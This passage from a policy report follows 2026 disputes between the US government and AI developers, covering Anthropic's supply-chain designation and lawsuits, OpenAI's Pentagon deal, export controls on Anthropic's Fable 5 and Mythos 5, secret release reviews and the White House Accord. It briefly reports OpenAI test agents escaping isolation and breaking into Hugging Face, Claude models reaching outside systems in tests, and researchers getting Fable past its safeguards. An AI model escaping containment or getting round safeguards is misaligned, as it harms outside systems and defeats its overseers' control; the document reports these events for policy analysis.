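Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", which appears in a list with "sabotage" and malicious functions, meant deceptive and subversive acts. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

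Henderson's warning is persuasive. Every frontier AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so any of them could meet the definition on the majority's reading. The remaining protection is the requirement that exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the court asked for little evidence of either. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* similarly notes that the decision may turn a tool for dealing with hostile suppliers into one against American companies whose restrictions get in the government's way.

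The majority said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. The different wording of the statutes explains part of the split, but not the disagreement about motive. Lin found that the government acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while Katsas found that it acted because the company refused a contract term. Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years without losing its clearance, which supports Katsas. The order to civilian agencies and the attempted boycott support Lin, but the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing either of them.

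The government's argument makes the contract explanation harder to accept. In California, its lawyers said they feared that Anthropic might secretly change the model whatever the contract said. If so, signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not have removed the danger, yet Hegseth had offered to drop the matter if Anthropic signed it.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work on the night of 27 February, hours after Hegseth's post, and soon published parts of the contract. It said it had three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring.

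The contract language was weaker than the list. It allowed the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes, but barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The main policy, a 2023 directive, calls for testing, senior review and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not ban autonomous weapons. The surveillance clause mostly promised to obey existing law. OpenAI said the contract held the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, though the published wording did not make this obvious.

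After heavy criticism, Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, and on 2 March he published added terms. Under these terms, the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. Its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the system without a further contract change. The terms came close to Anthropic's limit on surveillance, although words such as "intentionally" could still allow the use of data on Americans that an agency gathers while looking for something else.

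The Pentagon's lawyers are the first to interpret these terms, as they would be under any "lawful use" clause. OpenAI relies partly on technical protections. It said the models would run only in the cloud, behind safety filters it controls, and that its own security-cleared staff would be involved. It could also end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater".

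The safety layer also gives OpenAI more practical power over a deployed model than Anthropic had. Claude Gov's monitoring could not block a request or report back to Anthropic, whereas filters that OpenAI runs could in principle interrupt a military user's work. Under the D.C. Circuit's test, OpenAI would therefore be at least as easy to designate as Anthropic, but nobody tried because it had agreed to the Pentagon's terms. Designation depended more on whether a company accepted the clause than on how much control it kept.

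### The employees' letters

While the ultimatum was running, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to get each company to give in out of fear that the others would. They asked their leaders to refuse to allow domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing without human oversight.

A group of 38 people from major AI companies also told Lin that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology's dangers. In Washington, OpenAI and Google staff filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities on 13 March and another in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The docket lists only one outside brief supporting the government, from Thayer.

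The letters did not stop OpenAI from signing within hours of the deadline. They may have contributed to the changes of 2 March, but OpenAI was also facing criticism from customers and the press, and the effects cannot be separated. Their legal value was clearer, because Lin cited the 38 employees' brief as evidence that the government's actions were silencing people outside Anthropic.

### What the episode cost

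Anthropic told the court that without an injunction it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. The multibillion-dollar loss would be at least ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. More than 100 business customers contacted the company about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

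The feared collapse of Anthropic's business did not happen. The government cited the company's growth in the spring as proof that the label had done little harm, but the injunction was in force for most of that time, so the growth is weak evidence of what the full penalties would have done. Anthropic kept its two limits but lost direct Pentagon work and some contractors as customers, and it faced months of litigation with its largest potential government customer.

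The dispute harmed the government in several ways. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies removed or blocked Claude within days, and the National Nuclear Security Administration paused work that relied on it. Contractors had to search their products for Anthropic's software and redesign some of them. Trade associations told Lin that their members now feared similar treatment without any prior finding against them. Companies that expect such treatment have reason to charge more or to withhold their best models from the Pentagon.

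The government also wanted to use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. On 17 April, about six weeks after the designation, Amodei discussed cooperation on Mythos with senior White House officials. Around the same time, press reports said that NASA and the NSA were starting to use the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was therefore starting to use one Anthropic product while removing the others from its systems.

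In return, the Pentagon showed every other supplier what might happen if it refused to allow "any lawful use". It also won a precedent that lets it exclude a company without proving bad intent.

### The position in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary before all its judges. It argued that the panel had extended a law about hostile foreign actors to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the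 case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. There was no public sign of a decision by early December.

Meanwhile both rulings applied, and Anthropic could still refuse the two uses. Lin's permanent injunction blocked the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation, so civilian agencies could buy from Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's ruling let the Pentagon use the 2018 law to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, a contractor has to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells it to in writing.

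## Government influence over model releases, April to September 2026

While the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, Anthropic finished Mythos, a model that other parts of the government badly wanted. Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but shared it only with vetted organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable.

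Officials wanted more access to Mythos and more control over models like it. They pressed for federal agencies to get the model so they could test their own networks, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). By early May the White House was also considering a formal role in vetting new models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cites a New York Times report that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block them, which is close to what Trump eventually signed.

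### The order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May and had invited AI executives (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). He shelved it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns. That draft reportedly gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release, while the order he signed on 2 June allowed 30. The Washington lobbying firm BGR (2026) called the signed version scaled back, but *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. Both descriptions may be right, since changing only the number of days would have cut the government's time by two thirds.

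Under the White House order, the NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA before designating a covered frontier model. Because the classified test measures only skill at cyber operations, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be designated. The Commerce Department, whose staff had the most experience testing frontier models, got only a consulting role.

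The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross a classified threshold. The public cannot comment on the criteria, though it usually can when federal agencies set standards. The firm also expects foreign developers to have doubts about submitting their models to an American intelligence agency.

The rest of the arrangement is voluntary. A developer can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. The government's 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may wait much longer than that.

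The licensing clause protects companies less than officials later implied, because it limits only one section of the order. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and a third prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. The word "voluntary" therefore gave developers no defence against an official acting under a different statute.

### The export-control letter

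On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners, for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had tried to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

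Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter restricting access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company gave either model to a foreign national without a licence, and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. They took effect at once, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the restrictions as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The law firm warned that they could also affect American businesses whose foreign employees used in-house tools that passed requests to Fable automatically.

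The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, had found a way to make Fable do some security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Sacks, who no longer worked in the White House, considered the problem serious and said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any workaround.

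Anthropic had a strong interest in playing the matter down, and its first statement omitted that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic acknowledged this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, but added that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to keep that ability from attackers. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. The government never published its evidence, so the public record favours Anthropic on the technical question.

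The government's motive is less clear. Rozenshtein, a law professor, writes in a Lawfare commentary that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills, and that Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This makes the order look like a continuation of the supply-chain dispute. But within two weeks the White House had also asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, which is hard to explain as a grudge against Anthropic.

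Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on 15 June, and over the next two weeks the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, about 100 according to Quartz. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned to the market the next day after a 19-day absence.

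Anthropic gave undertakings in return, which Lutnick listed in his letter of 30 June. The company agreed to look for security risks in its models and deal with them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic published its own, more detailed version, in four parts:

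- Government partners get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic quickly tells officials about serious ways round its safeguards and shares its reports on misuse before publishing them.
- It sets up teams for joint research and gives the government computing power for testing.
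- It works with officials and competitors on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Commitments such as working diligently have no deadline or measure, so Commerce would decide for itself whether Anthropic had kept them. The department gained a say over every model that Anthropic might release later, in exchange for lifting a licence requirement on two models.

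Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee at a budget hearing that no other agency had reviewed the letter and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce had therefore been able to take a product off the world market on its own.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Officials have often used these "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains. The letters take effect immediately, without public notice or comment.

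Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but he restricted foreign nationals of every country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes. He also cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technology, which is broader but still applies to exports.

The remaining question is whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This applies only if the company releases the technology itself. A Fable user sends text to a server and receives text back, without seeing the model's weights or source code. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as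 a service outside these rules.

Commerce could reply that foreign rivals can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to the model and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself had complained that Chinese developers did this. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the possibility of distillation should not turn ordinary use of a model into a release, because the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from them.

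*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the government's authority plausible on a different theory. The regulations cover information necessary to develop controlled items, which could include hacking tools, so a model's answer containing such information might be controlled technology. This theory would be a reasonable basis for restricting dangerous answers but is a poor one for Lutnick's letter, which restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item they could help to make. The government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were failing, which was the point in dispute.

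Export law applies more easily to model weights, because the weights are the technology itself. But they never left Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would mainly have denied access to the company's own foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a lawyer and former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was so badly written that it might not cover chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover such use.

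Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left untested the theory that using a model is an export. If the theory is right, Commerce can require a licence for almost any American AI service with foreign users, one company at a time and by private letter. If it is wrong, the order was partly void, and Anthropic shut down two products to comply with it. Few companies would risk prosecution to test the theory, and Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing only weeks before.

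### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while the controls on Anthropic were in force. On 24 June, Sam Altman told staff that the company would first offer the model only to a small group of partners, at the federal government's request, according to The Information. The request came from the White House offices of the national cyber director and of science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

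According to Quartz (2026), Altman wrote in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", and Bloomberg put the first group at 20 partners. OpenAI's public announcement on 26 June, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), more mildly describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent officials a list. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending networks. On X, Altman accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

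CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone two days later, 13 days after the limited launch.

A White House official rejected the term. "No such permission is required or granted", the official said, and decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". This was legally accurate for OpenAI, which had received no order and could in theory have launched on 26 June. It was a less accurate description of events, because OpenAI had publicly said that it was limiting the release at the government's request and against its own preference.

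### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

The June order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the administration launched on 14 July as Gold Eagle. Frontier models can find flaws faster than people can repair them, and several organisations scanning the same software may report the same flaw. According to the White House (2026), Gold Eagle collects reports, checks them, ranks them by urgency and helps distribute the repairs. The announcement contains nothing about choosing who may use a model.

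Three days later CNBC reported, citing two anonymous sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the organisations on their early-access lists. One source said Gold Eagle would handle the approvals. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* treats this as a lasting transfer of power from the companies. It also reports a White House official's reply that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

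CNBC's source may have been wrong about Gold Eagle. The order sets up the clearinghouse in one section and the selection of trusted partners in another, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) treats them as separate programmes. Some of the same officials work on both, so a person close to one could easily have confused them. No later evidence shows Gold Eagle deciding who gets a model.

The claim that officials had begun to approve customers is much better supported, because it does not depend on anonymous sources. Anthropic wrote that it restored Mythos 5 to American organisations "following the US government's approval", and that it was still coordinating with officials over its remaining Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. OpenAI's chief executive described the same practice in his memo. The official denial was therefore too broad, at least for June. It is less certain whether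 the practice became a standing rule for later models, since neither company published one.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework by the June order's deadline, but it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The next day staff reviewed the text with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

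Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that meeting, who spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. "National security risks" also covers more than the hacking skill that the June order told the NSA to measure. Officials from several agencies conduct the review. They asked for models as close to launch as possible, and the models must stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

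The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and places no limits on them after release. This makes some sense, because approving specific users doesn't restrict access to a model that everyone can download. But it also excludes the Chinese open models that worried officials most. A day later the Daily Signal reported that the administration was considering including open models.

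Because the text is secret, outsiders can't tell whose access one reported rule would limit. Axios wrote that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* reads it the same way and relays an objection from the AI researcher John Schulman that if a company loses the use of a model once it submits it, staff may keep working with an earlier, less safe version. Such a rule would be a serious mistake only weeks after OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. But the rule may instead apply to government employees. The June order requires protection against insider risks when developers give officials access, which would naturally limit which officials can use the model.

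Both critics and advocates of AI regulation objected when the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating AI models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and argued that secret, voluntary rules could not govern such an important technology (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes most AI regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" worse than anything under Biden. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that the government might need to classify the test itself but saw no good reason to hide how the programme worked. Democratic senators asked to see the text, and the Foundation for American Innovation filed freedom-of-information requests for it.

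Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public view, and had co-sponsored a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, to bring that about. Her objection would remain even if the White House published everything, because the NSA would still set the threshold.

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. They ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. In the letter, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they concede that some portions may need to stay confidential. They argue that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and leave Congress to write laws without knowing the current rules.

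### Why companies comply with a voluntary scheme

No known part of the framework includes a penalty. Companies still had good reasons to comply, and the strongest was Anthropic's experience. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable, Anthropic declined, and the Commerce Department then ordered it to do so. Sacks gave this account to defend the administration, but it shows that a request can become an order with criminal penalties. OpenAI received a request about two weeks later.

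The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the letter to Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. No public document proves that OpenAI complied out of fear, and Altman told his staff that the company was cooperating because it was the quickest way to a full release. The two reasons are hard to separate, since cooperation was quickest partly because a company that refused might have been treated the same way as Anthropic.

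The think tank's term "licensing" is slightly inaccurate, however, because a licence holder normally gets protections in return. A reactor operator knows the conditions in advance and can appeal if the regulator withdraws the licence. Anthropic let the government test Fable before launch, but lost the model three days after launch. A cooperative company therefore had a weaker position than a licensed one, because it had similar duties but no licence to rely on.

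| Model | What officials did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | Tested it before release, then required a licence for foreign users on 12 June | Anthropic withdrew it for 19 days |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Required the same licence, then approved about 100 American organisations on 26 June | Anthropic restored it gradually |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited release | About 20 partners from 26 June, everyone from 9 July |
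| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received access before release | Google announced it on 21 July, with no reported delay |

Google's model shows that a review need not lead to a restriction. The administration was also divided. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Sacks warns that limiting access to the best American models departs from the strategy Trump had set a year earlier. He repeated the warning more forcefully in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test. A company that expected Sacks's side to win would have had less to fear from refusing the government.

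Customers could also make the scheme binding in practice, without further government action. Ropes & Gray expects that if most large developers take part, buyers and courts may come to treat participation as the normal standard of care. A bank choosing between two models might ask which one the government had reviewed, which would put developers of open models at a disadvantage because they have no clear way to submit them. This was still a prediction in 2026, but such pressure would survive a change of president more easily than a threat from the Commerce Department would.

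RUSI describes the wider change as quietly moving the question of access out of open politics and into national security. As a result, a company that accepts a request has nothing to challenge in court. Lutnick's letter led to a lawsuit within 11 days, but there was no order to sue over in OpenAI's case because the government had only made a request.

### Who gains from early access

Early access can greatly benefit the trusted partners. A software company that gets a model like Mythos before its competitors can fix its products first, and a bank can find weaknesses in its network before criminals have the same tool. The public also benefits if the partners run systems that many people depend on. The June order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which could hardly pay for such work themselves. But officials who choose the partners also choose which businesses get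 this advantage. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving early access to only one political party. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a secret list of partners would hide it from outsiders.

The balance is less favourable for developers. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that companies have only a short time to earn high margins before competitors catch up. If that time is six months, a 30-day review that begins when the model is otherwise ready takes up about a sixth of it. The loss is much smaller if the developer runs its own final tests during the review, which gives officials a reason to ask for nearly finished models. Ball also doubted that anyone would build $100 billion data centres to serve only the 100 or so companies Washington approved of.

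In exchange, the developer gets free expert testing, better relations with officials who control export licences and contracts, and some hope of avoiding a surprise, though Fable's withdrawal shows how uncertain that last benefit is. Developers at the August meeting also learned the rules before their competitors did. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues that this favours the large companies. The advantage is probably modest, because a smaller company without a state-of-the-art model has nothing to submit. It would grow if a smaller company caught up and had to guess at requirements its rivals had known for months.

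Frontier developers with good government relations probably benefited slightly, but Anthropic clearly did not. Before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models after outside testing, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His company then became subject to that power without those safeguards.

### Reviews by December 2026

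The June order remained the basis for reviews. Developers showed new models to officials, as OpenAI did in August with its next family, Astra. CAISI tested the models under its voluntary agreements with the companies, the NSA's director could designate them as covered, and White House offices discussed timing and early users with the developers. No law required any of these steps. The power to stop a release came from the Commerce Department's disputed reading of export law, which was separate from the review.

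After September the administration put more emphasis on companies checking themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the June reviews with the voluntary accord six companies signed on 29 September, which relies on internal controls and outside auditors. When officials met the signatories on 3 December, they set dates for hiring those auditors and for board committees to review compliance, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

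## The White House Accord and calls for binding rules, July to December 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI complained about how the government had delayed their newest models. By the end of November both were asking for limits on how quickly anyone could build more powerful models, and Anthropic's chief executive wanted Congress to let officials block training runs. The Trump administration declined to impose binding requirements and accepted a signed promise instead.

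### The break-in at Hugging Face and the employees' letter

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody at OpenAI had intended the attack. The company paused its testing while it improved the isolation, and Sam Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", according to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026).

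The break-in gave politicians a concrete case of what researchers had mostly described as a future risk. By late September Anthropic had also reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems during tests, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

On 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatures, and more soon followed. The letter does not mention the break-in. The signatories wrote that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until people no longer understood or controlled the results. Society might then need to buy time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools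 to slow the whole frontier at once. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

The letter asks for a means of slowing down and leaves open whether anyone should use it, though press accounts, including one from ARY News, often described it as a request to slow down. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the letter's wording let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether it had arrived. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that staff expected research to accelerate, but weaker evidence that they wanted officials to hold their employers back.

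Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories included senior figures such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Altman did not sign, though OpenAI later endorsed the letter. He said that the industry might have to pace its work, and that any slowdown would have to avoid looking like regulatory capture (companies steering the rules to their own advantage) or collusion between the leading companies. Opponents later made both accusations.

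In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). The stockbrokers' body can punish its members because federal law requires brokers to join it and a federal agency supervises it, so an AI version without such a law would be another voluntary organisation.

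### The September call for a slowdown

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that went further than the letter. He wrote that his views had hardened because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because the Hugging Face agents had carried out attacks that went beyond their task. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents with bad aims could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

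The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the co-founder's plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and its allies would seek an understanding with other governments, including China's.

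Altman agreed within hours and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Altman replied indirectly by raising the prospect of a Nobel Peace Prize, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reports that David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. To avoid this, the companies would have to agree to slow down together, but agreements between competitors to hold back their products may violate antitrust law. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. Amodei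 had conceded that some of the most useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need the government's support.

The government could have given that support without ordering anyone to do anything. In June, Trump had used the Defense Production Act to let weapons makers work together with some antitrust protection. That Act exists to expand production, so it is poorly suited to an agreement to go slower, but Congress could write a similar protection for AI safety. Sacks was right that companies could act before Washington did, but wrong if he meant that they could act together without antitrust risk.

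### The accord of 29 September

Less than three weeks later, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which run much of the computing that frontier models depend on, did not sign.

The accord fills about a page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it, including the four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

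1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical threats, and that keep it from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the same controls.
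4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

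The accord contains no penalties. It does not require companies to publish what their auditors find, or give anyone outside a company the power to stop a release. Business Standard reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can hire its own auditor and agree with it on what to test. The 2023 commitments to the Biden White House were also voluntary, but they committed companies to publishing what their models could and could not do.

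The accord's internal layers work only if managers act on the warnings they receive. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one the accord describes could have raised the same warnings and been ignored. The board committee is meant to prevent this, and at some companies it might. At Meta, however, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and could replace committee members who tried to overrule him.

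The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable after the companies met the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) sets out the timetable in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The deadline for the board committee is softer, as the companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January to review compliance (CNA, 2026).

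The timetable makes it easier for outsiders to notice a company that does nothing, but it gives them little help in judging quality, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work and the steps are in an odd order. Companies hire the auditors a month before they must have standards in place, and a committee that meets on 31 January may be reviewing compliance with standards that took effect the same day. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days after Trump announced it, or about 1 February, so it will probably have few audit results to draw on.

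### The outside evaluators

By then Anthropic and OpenAI had gone beyond the accord by letting outside researchers work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had received access much like an employee's. In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two specialise in examining the inner workings of models.

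| | Auditor under the accord | METR staff at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Left to each company | Roughly that of an employee | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Findings | Go to a board committee | METR may publish, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors may publish independently |
| What the company may hold back | No rule | Narrow redactions | Confidential information, and it may ask for a delay |
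| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

Anthropic gave its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish than it gave METR. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes both companies' commitments but concludes that neither has given evaluators the full access an employee has, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

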